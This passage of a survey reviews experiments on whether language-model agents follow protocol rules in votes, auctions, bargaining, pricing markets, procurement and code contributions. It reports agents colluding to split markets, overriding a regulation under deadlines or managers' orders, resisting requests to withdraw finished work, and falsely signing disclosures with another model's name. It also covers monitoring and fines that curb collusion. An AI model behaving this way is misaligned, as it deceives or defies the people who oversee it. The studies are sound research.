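The scoring separates invalid ballots, such as rankings that omit a candidate, from strategic ones. A valid ballot that differs from the true ranking counts as a successful manipulation if it improves the result. It is a near miss if another ballot would have helped but this one did not, and a false manipulation if no ballot could have helped. These labels cannot distinguish strategy from carelessness. For example, a voter under plurality might accidentally swap its second and third choices. The swap does not affect the count, but the benchmark records it as a false manipulation if no ballot could have helped.

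The paper does not include any model results. It reports that in elections that can be manipulated, a random valid ballot would succeed 30% of the time under instant-runoff, 27% under plurality, 22% under Copeland, 19% under approval and 13% under Borda. A model would have to beat these rates to show any skill at manipulation, but they can't be used to predict which rule models would exploit most. For a prompt-only vote, the most useful result would be how often a model told to vote truthfully does so when it can see that lying would help it. If the harness hid the other ballots, the temptation would be much weaker, because a voter would have to guess which false ballot would help.

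### Accepting the result

A vote settles a matter only if the agents who lost act on the outcome. Kaesberg tested something close to this by showing individual agents the group's answer and asking whether they agreed. Agents rejected about 20% of the answers on three tests and about 70% on StrategyQA. When they could also read the discussion, they rejected only about 10%. Replacing the rejected answers made the results slightly worse on two tests and barely changed them on the others.

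The prompt asked the agents to evaluate the answer critically, so an agent that objected was not breaking a rule. A test of whether agents accept the result of a vote would have an agent vote for A, lose to B, and then carry out a task that depends on B. If the agent kept working with A without saying so, it would defeat the purpose of the vote, even if every ballot was valid and the count was correct.

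## Auctions and bargaining

Unlike the voting rules above, a second-price auction is strategy-proof. Researchers therefore know the right bid and can measure how far a model's bid is from it. In nearly all of these experiments, models act only as bidders, while code picks the winner and sets the price.

### Why truthful bidding is safe

The table gives a case-by-case check of the earlier argument for truthful bidding. As before, v is the item's value to the bidder and m is the highest rival bid, so winning is worth v − m. The bidder's own bid is b.

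| Untruthful bid | Highest rival bid m | Gain from bidding b | Gain from bidding v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high (b > v) | Below v | v − m | v − m |
| Too high | Between v and b | v − m, which is a loss | 0 |
| Too high | Above b | 0 | 0 |
| Too low (b < v) | Below b | v − m | v − m |
| Too low | Between b and v | 0 | v − m, which is a profit |
| Too low | Above v | 0 | 0 |

The untruthful bid never earns more than the truthful one, and in two of the six cases it earns less. Ties do not change this, because winning and losing are both worth zero if m equals v, and if m equals b, the tie-break gives one of the results in the neighbouring rows.

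Economists call truthful bidding only weakly dominant because an untruthful bid often leaves the bidder no worse off. An auction can therefore end with the right winner and the right price even if the winner bid far more or less than it valued the item.

Strategy-proofness is a property of the auction rule and does not predict what a model will bid. The proof also assumes that each bidder has one fixed value for the item. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that language models violate this assumption, because the same model can rank outcomes differently under different prompts. Its theorem states that in Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanisms, which extend the second-price auction to several items, an agent with such preferences does strictly better by misreporting for some assignment of prompts. Most auction experiments avoid the problem by stating the value as a number in the prompt.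 The problem would remain for agents that have to judge for themselves what an item is worth to their owners.

### The same auction with two models

Albayaydh and Zhao ran a sealed-bid auction 30 times with each of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout (17 billion active parameters). The values were $40, $65 and $90 each time.

Their auction schema has three types of message: a bid, a later reveal of that bid, and the result. Besides the secrecy and commitment rules described earlier, it includes an invariant that the winner must pay for the harm its presence causes the other bidders. When only one item is for sale, that harm equals the second-highest bid. Without the $90 bidder, the $65 bidder would have won an item it valued at $65, so the $90 bidder pays $65.

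If a message breaks an invariant, a checking layer between the agents returns it to its sender with an error. If a message is legal but looks like a mistake, such as an offer that is worse for its sender than the sender's previous one, the layer flags it but still delivers it. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that the layer cannot detect manipulation in the wording of a well-formed message.

| Result over 30 auctions | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
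|---|---|---|
| Item went to the $90 bidder | 30 | 30 |
| Winner bid exactly $90 | 1 | 30 |
| Range of winning bids | $75–$100 | $90 every time |
| Average shortfall below $90 | $0.93 | $0 |

Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a rule's guarantee does not automatically carry over to a model's behaviour, and that swapping the model can invisibly change how a market works. The data support this, although Llama 3.1's errors were harmless here because the bidders' values were far apart, and all its winning bids were well above $65. Its bids had a standard deviation of $5.43. If two bidders with errors of that size had valued the item at $88 and $90, the $88 bidder would have won about 40% of the time, assuming independent and normally distributed errors.

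The checking layer was active in all 60 auctions, so this experiment does not show what it contributed. It could not have made Llama 3.1 bid truthfully, because it had access only to the messages and could not compare a bid with the bidder's private value. The published results also leave out the prices the winners paid.

### Rewording the rules

*Engineering Simplicity*, from September 2026, changed only the prompt's explanation and kept the auction the same. Three copies of a model bid against one another, each with a random value from $0 to $49. The main tests used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. The researchers chose these older models because they make enough mistakes to leave room for improvement. The table gives the average distance between bid and value across the four models.

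| Change to the prompt | Standard wording | Changed wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sets out what happens if the bid wins or loses, and notes that the bid does not set the price | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| States that the bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what it pays | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| Instruction to consider the worst case for each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Describes the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids | $3.20 | $3.55 |
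| Instruction to predict what the others will bid | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Instruction to be risk-averse | $3.20 | $4.71 |

Both explanations that helped contain the main idea of the proof. Their improvements are statistically significant when tested alone (p = 0.017 and 0.015) but narrowly miss significance after correction for all twenty wordings in the study. Thinking about opponents made bids worse, perhaps because it distracted the models from a strategy that works whatever the opponents do. In a school-matching procedure where honest ranking is also the best strategy, one short explanation of why rejections are harmless cut the share of wrongly ordered school pairs from 4.2% to 0.2%.

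Each model also wrote a short plan before bidding. The most common plan was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, but not in a second-price auction. GPT-4o seems to have used much the same plan under every payment rule. On average it bid 82% of its value in first-price auctions, and 88% in both second-price and third-price auctions. With three bidders, the theoretical bids are 67%, 100% and 200% of value, respectively.

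A designer who judges prompts by the explanations in the agents' plans could easily choose the wrong prompt. Bids improved with the sentence about whether the bidder wins, but none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point. The instruction to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed it from 2% to 43%, with no clear effect on the bids.

Newer models did far better with the standard wording. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were off by an average of $0.03. But with the "price to win" wording, which describes exactly the same auction, Claude Sonnet 5 went from perfectly truthful bids to an average error of $8.70. In 145 plans, it correctly derived the best bid for a different format, the first-price auction, which is two-thirds of a bidder's value when there are three bidders. For an average value of $24.50, that bid is about $8 too low.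 The same wording raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's error from $0.12 to $2.24 and had no effect on the two GPT-5 models. A paraphrase that looks harmless to a designer can therefore lead a capable model to follow a different protocol, and testing it on another model may not reveal the problem.

Gemma and GPT-4o also bid in an ascending clock auction. Code raises the price in steps of 50 cents, and at each step every bidder chooses to stay or leave. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which the runner-up dropped out. The best strategy is to stay until the price reaches one's value, which is equivalent to bidding one's value in a second-price auction. In this format, Gemma's average underbid fell from $5.30 to $0.30 and GPT-4o's from $3.30 to $0.50.

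### Model bidders and human bidders

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, compared five models with people in seven auction formats. The table shows results for five of the formats, from the paper's September 2026 version. Each figure is the average error as a percentage of the average theoretically correct bid. The human figures are approximate because the researchers reconstructed them from summary statistics in older experiments.

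| Format | Humans | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, independent values | 24.8 | 0.1 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 24.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, independent values | 5.6 | 0.2 | 8.7 | 3.0 | 9.7 | 54.9 |
| Second-price, correlated values | 9.3 | 1.4 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 53.1 |
| Ascending clock, correlated values | 3.5 | None completed | 0.8 | Too few bids | 5.7 | Too few bids |
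| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 14.8 | 40.6 | 30.9 | 27.2 | 32.3 |

People and the three older large models all made bigger errors in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, where bidders only need to bid their true value. But people and models often erred in opposite directions. In second-price auctions with independent values, people mostly bid above their value, while 81% of GPT-4o's inaccurate bids were too low. Experience with human bidders is therefore a poor guide to how much revenue an auction among models will raise.

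GPT-5-mini was nearly perfect in the sealed-bid auctions with private values but did not complete a single clock auction. The protocol required an answer at each price, and the model instead stated the best strategy outright. The failure was evidently not due to misunderstanding the auction.

In the last row of the table, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only a noisy estimate of that value. The bidder with the highest estimate has usually overestimated, so it tends to pay too much if it bids that estimate, a problem called the winner's curse. The proof of truthful bidding does not apply here, because the bidders do not know v. Even GPT-5-mini made substantial errors. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* reports that ChatGPT and DeepSeek bidders also suffered from the winner's curse at high valuations, even though they lowered their bids somewhat to allow for it.

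Shah and colleagues also tested describing the sealed bid as the price at which the bidder would automatically drop out of an imaginary clock auction. In a separate set of second-price auctions, this description reduced GPT-4o's error from 11.8% to 6.2% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 8.1% to 7.1%, but raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 5.0% to 9.3%. In a group of different models, the same explanation of the rules could therefore help some bidders and mislead others.

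### Bargaining over two goods

Bargaining usually has no strategy that is best whatever the other side does. A protocol can still specify whose turn it is, what counts as an offer and when the talks end.

In Albayaydh and Zhao's bargaining task, two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent values A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the other has the opposite values. If each takes all of its preferred good, they earn 400 points in total. Splitting both goods evenly earns 300, an efficiency of 75%.

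As described earlier, the three conditions are a bare goal (unstructured), a message schema (structured), and the schema with the checking layer switched on. The schema allows three message types: offer, accept, and reject-and-exit. Each row of the table covers 30 runs.

| Model | Condition | Reached a deal | Average efficiency of deals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unstructured | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
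| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured and checked | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Unstructured | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Structured | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Structured and checked | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

The difference between the unstructured and structured rows of this table shows the effect of giving the agents a protocol. It is not a comparison of prose with code, because the unstructured prompt contained no protocol. The protocol helped Scout find better trades, while Llama 3.1 remained close to the value of an even split.

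Comparing the structured and checked rows comes closer to isolating the effect of enforcement. Every run in both conditions ended in a deal, and the differences in average efficiency could be due to chance. Albayaydh and Zhao emphasise that checking made the results less variable with both models. The reduction is clear for Llama 3.1, but Scout's is too small to distinguish from chance in 30 runs.

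There was little reason to expect checking to raise efficiency, since an even split breaks none of the invariants. One invariant may even hinder bargaining, because it limits the two agents' latest claims on each good to a total of 100%. If one agent claims 70% of A and the other counters by claiming 40%, the total is 110%, so the rule, read literally, would block an ordinary counter-offer. The results do not include the number of blocked messages, so it is unclear how often the agents broke the protocol or whether the software applied this rule as written. The sample program in the paper also checks only one of the two agents.

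Some of the apparent failures in the unstructured runs came from the software that read the transcripts. An early version found deals in only 70% of Llama 3.1's runs. After the researchers corrected it and ran the experiment again, the figure was 90%. They then read the three remaining failures and found that two were real agreements, one missing the required word ACCEPT and the other with it on the wrong line. In the third, an agent had added ACCEPT to its own counter-offer. The true rate was therefore about 97%. In the auctions, the software also misread some bids at first, because it took the first number in Scout's reply as the bid, and that was sometimes the number of a step in its reasoning.

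In a live market, these measurement errors would also disrupt trade, because nobody would ship the goods if both agents treated a deal as made but the harness did not register it.

Albayaydh and Zhao also tried a task in which three agents had to divide five jobs. Each agent knew only its own costs, and they had six rounds to agree on the same assignment out of 243 possible ones. Only 1 of 24 runs succeeded, with an efficiency of 52.2%, before the researchers ran out of API quota. A programming error also gave the strict message format to the agents that were meant to be unstructured. The researchers kept no transcripts, so they could only guess at the cause. The result shows little more than that this set-up did not work with Llama 3.1 8B.

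### The cost of delay and the limits of a budget

Agents can agree almost every time and still lose much of a deal's value through delay. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied bargaining between buyers and sellers with private information, in which a deal loses value with each round. The models reached agreement in 98% to 99% of cases but took about three rounds, compared with 1 or 1.5 in the theoretical benchmark. Their deals captured about 95% of the possible value before accounting for delay, but only about 66% after.

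Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured rule-following separately from how often the agents reached a deal in *TERMS-Bench*. They had 13 models bargain over a price with a software opponent whose behaviour they controlled. An agent had to stay within the price limits, could not take back a concession, and could not accept before the opponent had made an offer. In some runs the buyer's maximum was below the seller's minimum, so any deal was a mistake. The strongest models nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but still differed in how well they followed the rules.

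Code can easily enforce a spending limit. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), the harness intercepts any purchase above the buyer's budget and has the model respond again. This prevents overspending, but the buyer may still bargain badly. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers with larger budgets tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it was below their limit. Discounts differed by nearly 9% between the budgets with the best and worst results. Telling an agent its spending limit can therefore cost its owner money, even if the agent never exceeds it.

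### Models as auctioneers

Researchers rarely let a model run the auction. In *BLAST* (2026), a system for trading radio spectrum, code on a blockchain runs second-price auctions with hashed bids, and the models only buy and sell. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), models played the seller, chose a reserve price (the lowest price at which the item may sell), and earned more in total than human sellers did. Choosing a reserve price is a business decision, so it does not test whether a model can compute the winner and the payment.

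The closest test of that skill comes from matching markets, where a clearing house pairs members of two groups according to their rankings of one another. A matching is stable if no two members both prefer each other to their assigned partners. The standard method, deferred acceptance, always finds a stable matching. Each member of one group proposes to its favourite in the other. Each recipient provisionally keeps the best proposal and rejects the rest. Rejected members then propose to their next choices, and the process repeats until there are no more rejections.

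*Matching Markets Meet LLMs* (Hosseini, Khanna and Singh, 2025) tested seven models on 300 such markets with 10, 20 or 50 members on each side. The better reasoning models solved most of the small markets, while Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash could not solve even those. In the largest markets with random preferences, Gemini 2.5 Pro found a stable matching 8% of the time and the other six models never did.

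Adding exact step-by-step instructions for deferred acceptance made no real difference. The models could already identify the method and its steps, but they failed in carrying the steps out. A random market with 50 members on each side takes roughly 200 proposals. By the compounding formula, an error rate of 1.3% per proposal would be enough to reduce the success rate to 8%. *Reasoning with Preference Constraints* (2025) found a similar decline in markets where one institution can accept several students, and no single prompt worked best for all the models.

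These models date from 2025 or earlier, and finding the two highest of three bids is far easier than matching 100 participants. A current model would probably price a small single-item auction correctly almost every time. VCG auctions for several items are harder because the auctioneer must solve a new allocation problem for each winner to work out how the other bidders would have fared without that winner.

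Albayaydh and Zhao's schema assigns the payment calculation to the auctioneer and includes the correct price among its invariants. To enforce that invariant, the checking software has to calculate the price itself. The harness can then charge that price, so a model doesn't need to calculate it too.

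## Rules that cost the agent something to follow

Some rules require an agent to give up profit, disappoint a user or abandon finished work, so an agent that is able to follow them may still not do so. But agents also break rules when they gain nothing by it, as when an auctioneer model names the wrong price, so a high violation rate doesn't prove that an agent was unwilling to comply. The best evidence comes from giving a model the same rule with and without the sacrifice. Sikaroudi's airline agent, which always asked for confirmation until customers objected, provides one such comparison. The broken promises in the Diner's Dilemma don't provide one, because no rule required the agents to keep them.

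### Two firms and two products

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had language models run two firms that sold the same two products. In each round, both firms chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as their combined output of it rose. Economists call this Cournot competition. The agents could not talk to each other, but they saw up to 30 past rounds and kept notes. Their goal, stated in the prompt, was to maximise long-run profit.

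Firms in such a market can earn more by dividing it between them. In the 2024 study by Lin and colleagues that the experiment replicates, each product's price starts at $100 and falls by 50 cents with every unit on the market. Each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and its cheaper product is its rival's more expensive one. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns $1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product and sells 60 units at $70, it earns $1,800. Either firm could then earn another $200 in a round by making 20 units of its rival's product, so the division lasts only while both forgo that gain.

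The experiment compared three regimes, with 90 runs each. In the first, the agents had no rule against collusion. In the second, the prompt banned coordinating output, dividing the products and restricting supply. In the third, software monitored the market for signs that the firms were dividing the products and responded with warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspension. The researchers graded collusion from 0 to 4 by how far each firm's specialisation and each product's concentration in one firm exceeded the competitive level.

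| Result | No rule | Written ban | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion (grade 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe (grade 3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Mean grade, all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Mean grade, two Grok-4 Fast firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Mean grade, two GPT-5 Mini firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Mean grade, two Gemini 2.5 Flash firms | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |

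The written ban did not reliably reduce collusion. Severe collusion fell from 45 runs to 40, a difference that chance could easily produce, although a true reduction of as much as 20 percentage points would also fit the data. Grok-4 Fast colluded less under the ban and GPT-5 Mini colluded more, but each average comes from only 15 runs.

The ban also included an instruction to choose the quantities that "maximise YOUR firm's profit". A firm that can make one product more cheaply might specialise in it for that reason alone, and the text did not specify how much specialisation was too much. Some violations may therefore result from the rule's vagueness.

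The sanctions made division unprofitable rather than impossible. Apart from 12 suspensions, the software left the firms free to produce what they liked. Division stops being profitable once pS is at least as large as the gain from it, where p is the chance of a penalty and S is its size. In the example above, the gain is $356 a round and the lowest fine takes $630 of an $1,800 profit, so a 56% chance of a fine is enough to deter division.

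The sanctioned agents also received a written notice every round, with their current status, the penalties they had paid and advice to diversify across products. No group received the notices without the fines, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of clearer and more frequent text. The software also penalised the same market features that the researchers used to measure collusion, which biases the comparison in favour of sanctions. The threat of sanctions alone was usually not enough, since the software issued at least one warning or fine in 81 of the 90 runs.

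### Bans on collusion with other models

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that written prohibitions do not reliably bind agents under pressure to optimise. They tested one text on three small, fast models from 2025. Other researchers have tried similar bans in markets where the agents set prices instead of quantities, with very different results.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), telling agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, pushed prices below the competitive level and almost down to cost. The agents gave up even the profit that ordinary competition would have allowed, so the ban had a stronger effect than it needed to. The result may differ from the Cournot experiment's because a seller in a price market can easily see that charging less avoids collusion, while a Cournot firm has to work out a suitable mix of two products.

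Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that a written warning lowered the prices set by DeepSeek-V3.1 agents but left them above the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the firms' profits brought prices close to the competitive level in the condition where they had been highest. Adding another active seller lowered prices the most.

In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, raised its prices when told to avoid collusion. Its average price was $1.67 when the prompt asked only for maximum profit and $1.90 when the prompt also included the rule against collusion. Adding a definition of a cartel raised the price to $2.07, above the $1.93 that would have earned the firms the most, and nearly wiped out the extra profit from high prices. An agent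 secretly trying to collude would have no reason to price that high. The model probably lacked the ability to connect the rule with the price it had to set.

### A rule that costs $2,400

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested a rule that cost money to follow. Twelve models each acted as a company's purchasing assistant and recommended one of five sellers of toner cartridges. The cheapest seller charged $2,800. The cheapest one with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and offered lower quality and slower delivery. The system prompt asked the assistant to watch costs and described a state regulation in one of three ways: as a command to use certified sellers, as a neutral statement that a regulation covered such purchases, or as an optional standard.

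Researchers combined each wording with four levels of information about fines and ran each combination 25 times. Across all combinations, the models chose a certified seller in 43.5% to 89.5% of cases, depending on the model. These averages exaggerate disobedience, because an agent that chooses an uncertified seller when certification is optional has not broken a rule. The table shows four of the conditions separately for six of the models.

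| Model | Command, no fine mentioned | Command, small fine | Neutral statement, no fine mentioned | Optional, large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 79% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 32% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 18% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% | 27% |

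With a plain command and no mention of a fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time, although this added $2,400 to their employer's bill and nearly doubled the price of the order. The claim that agents do not follow rules written in prose is therefore too broad, since these models did so when nothing else in the prompt weakened the rule.

The small fine made some models obey the command less often, though five of the twelve still obeyed it every time. The prompt described an audit as "unlikely but possible" and the fine as $2,400. For their analysis, Okamoto and colleagues assumed about a 20% chance of an audit, which makes the expected fine $480, far less than the saving. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance dropped from 100% to 34%, then returned to 100% when the prompt described a likely fine of $7,200. The researchers compare this with a study of daycare centres, where parents collected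 their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. However, the prompt introduced the fine and the low risk of an audit together, so the low risk may have caused the drop.

In 96% of 6,743 violations across the whole study, the agent mentioned the regulation in its explanation, usually while giving a reason to override it. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) similarly argues that agents under growing pressure still show awareness of a policy but start to reinterpret or discount it. The paper adds that such pressure is not a psychological state of the model.

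### Managers and deadlines

Okamoto and colleagues then added competing instructions to the neutral statement of the regulation. When a manager had authorised the assistant to use any seller, compliance fell to 0% in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine level. Deadlines had an even broader effect. When the prompt included a small fine and an employee who urgently needed the order, no model chose a certified seller more than 9% of the time.

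An extra instruction to follow all laws "regardless of user request" restored compliance to 100% only for Qwen 3.5 Flash. Compliance reached 45% for gpt-oss-120b and stayed at 0% for three other models. But the certified sellers needed at least a week to deliver, so the agent could not satisfy both the regulation and an urgent order. These figures also come from the neutral wording, which did not clearly make certification mandatory, so they don't measure how often agents would obey a plain command under a deadline.

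*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) compared agents' compliance under pressure and without it on a larger scale. Its benchmark, MAC-Bench, contains 847 rules from sources such as data protection laws and security standards. Agents work with simulated databases and files, and an auditor checks the complete record of their actions. The compliance score gives serious violations more weight.

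| Model | No pressure | Order from a senior figure | Urgent deadline | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.2% | 78.5% | 82.1% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 62.1% | 75.4% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 40.2% | 62.5% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.3% | 30.1% | 45.8% | 19.8% |

Under combined pressure, the twelve models in the main test scored between 18.2% and 52.1% but still completed most of their tasks. The same models scored at least 95% without pressure, so the drop is hard to explain by unclear rules, although the system prompt contained a general charter of obligations and an agent may not always have known the exact rule. Most of the models are old by the standards of late 2026, but GPT-5 did worse under either kind of pressure than the older GPT-4o.

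Scores also depended on how the agents were arranged. Under combined pressure, GPT-4o scored 38.5% when a coordinating agent delegated work to others and 72.1% as a single agent that reasoned before each action. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents in a hierarchy focus only on their own part of the task and overlook the policy. If so, dividing a protocol among several agents could make them more likely to break its rules, even if each agent received the same text.

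### Rules that the agent never opened

An agent can also break a rule because it never read the rule. Many open-source projects now have policies on contributions from AI. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four coding agents on fixing bugs in 49 such projects and preparing the fixes for submission. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the lowest and highest compliance among the four.

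| Rule | Unaided | Rule quoted in a file the harness loads | After one message naming the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Disclose the use of AI truthfully | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Refuse, because the project bans AI contributions | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Hand a step over to a human | 0% | Not estimated | 0–33% |

Unaided agents sometimes followed rules that add a step, but never followed rules to refuse or hand over. However, they opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, and 242 of the 248 violations came from runs where they had not opened it. Those 242 violations show that the agents did not look for rules, but not whether they would have obeyed them. The successes are equally hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 92% of cases, apparently because it usually runs checks anyway.

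This problem disappears when the rule is quoted in a file that the harness loads automatically. Disclosure then rose sharply for three of the four agents, but GPT-5.5 refused in only 3 of 30 runs and the other three agents still never refused. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues waited until an agent had finished, then told it that the project banned AI contributions and asked it to withdraw its work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew it in 7 of 30 cases and GPT-5.5 in none. The researchers conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work but resist those that undo it.

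The scoring of the bans is open to dispute. The agents prepared their contributions in a sandbox, and the researchers counted this as submitting them. But an agent could reasonably fix the bug, as the user had asked, and leave the user to decide whether to submit the fix. This objection is weaker once someone has directly asked the agent to withdraw. The results on handing over are also rough, because each agent had only 9 or 10 usable runs, and 0 out of 9 is compatible with a true rate of about one in three.

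An agent told that it had violated the disclosure rule could respond by adding a false disclosure. GPT-5.3-Codex scored only 55% on disclosure after feedback because it often signed its work with the name of another company's model, such as "Claude". The harness runs the model, so it could fill in the correct name automatically.

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) presents SWE-CC, a benchmark that checks whether agents follow 823 policies from twelve projects, on topics such as code style, tests and commit messages. The prompt told the agents where to find the policies and asked them to look, but they tried to do so in only 28.9% of runs and retrieved any policy text in 12.6%. The agents broke 43.1% of the policies that applied.

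The researchers then placed all of a project's policies in one local file. The agents opened it in 91.6% of runs, yet average compliance rose only from 57% to 66%. The gain was largest for rules on commits, where compliance rose from about 62% to 89%. For rules about AI contributions, such as disclosing the tools used, it rose from about 18% to 29%. Agents often needed to read the policies to comply, but reading them was far from enough. They may have been unwilling to follow the remaining rules, or they may have lost track of a few, since some files contained more than 100 policies.

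### The wording of a rule

Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, tested a rule that takes almost no effort to follow. The agent had to include a short marker comment in every Python function it added or changed. They put the rule at the end of the project's instruction file in one of four wordings: a direct instruction, the same instruction with a reason, a condition ("If you add or modify a Python function...") or a prohibition ("Never add or modify a Python function without..."). A session counted as compliant only if every Python function the agent added or changed had the marker.

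| Model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The conditional wording did worse than the direct one with all four models, although the difference for Qwen3-Coder-Next is too small to mean anything. Logically, both wordings require the same thing. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that an agent overlooks a conditional rule more easily because it first has to judge whether the condition applies. They tested only one sentence per style, so the result may also depend on the particular sentences. If the effect is general, it is a problem for protocols, whose rules are often conditional, such as "if all the bids are in, close the auction."

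With the best wording, even Claude Opus 5 left out at least one marker in more than a fifth of sessions. This is a useful baseline for the rules above that the agent gives something up to follow. For example, a 20% violation rate on a rule against collusion would not by itself be evidence that the agent preferred profit to following the rule.

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied how well agents followed the instructions in such files in real projects. They produced automatic checks for 4,123 instructions, but only 2,053 applied to any commits by coding agents. Agents followed 54.4% of those 2,053 in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none, with an average compliance rate of 59.8%. The evidence for any single instruction is limited, because half of the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, and 29% of a sample of the checks did not test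 the instruction correctly.

The split between instructions that agents always followed and those they never followed remained among instructions with at least five relevant commits. An agent that obeys one written rule may therefore ignore another in the same file every time, so a designer has to test each rule of a protocol separately.

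## How prompt failures differ from program failures

When a designer tests each rule of a protocol, a passed test proves less about a prompt than about a program, because the two fail in different ways.

### Whether a failure recurs

A bug in a program usually recurs. If a sorting routine mishandles a tie, it does so every time, so a programmer can reproduce the failure, fix the code and rerun the same case. Some bugs appear only now and then because they depend on the timing of several processes. A language model samples its words from a probability distribution, so the same auctioneer prompt with the same three bids may produce the right price 99 times and a wrong one the next.

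Setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely next word, does not fully remove this variation. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, used that setting for a game called the Stag Hunt, in which four players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. A player who chooses the stag earns 10 if all four do and nothing otherwise, while a player who chooses the hare always earns 3. Four different models played the same game 20 times, and 98% of their first choices were for the stag. The other 2% is less than the quarter of the choices that each model made, so at least one model must have chosen the stag in some trials and the hare in others.

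The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect. Before choosing, each player sent a one-word message, and in some trials the software limited who could read it. Only one of the two sets of prompts described these limits. The table shows how often all four players chose the stag.

| Messages an agent could read | Prompt describes the limits | Prompt omits them |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
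| Two neighbours' | 5% | 100% |
| The central agent's only (the centre reads all) | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues suggest that agents became wary once they knew some players were hidden from them. But the shorter prompts also left out the number of players, which may matter because cooperation differed by 30 points even in the first row, where no messages were hidden. A program that chose its move from the messages it received would have behaved the same way in both columns.

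*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures how far consistent accuracy falls below accuracy on a single try. The benchmark, which Google published in November 2026, has 544 easy questions in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies the top model as GPT-6.2 Astra, with 92.4%.

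Part of this drop comes from repetition alone, since four independent tries that each have a 97% chance of success all succeed only 89% of the time. The exam also concentrates on weak spots, because the researchers kept only seed questions that at least one of five test models got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and an auctioneer model that reads bids as text doesn't need it. The scores therefore aren't an estimate of how often such a model would misprice a sale. But they do show that a model with a high score on one try can still fail some of the time when a protocol runs the same step every day.

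### Proof and sampling

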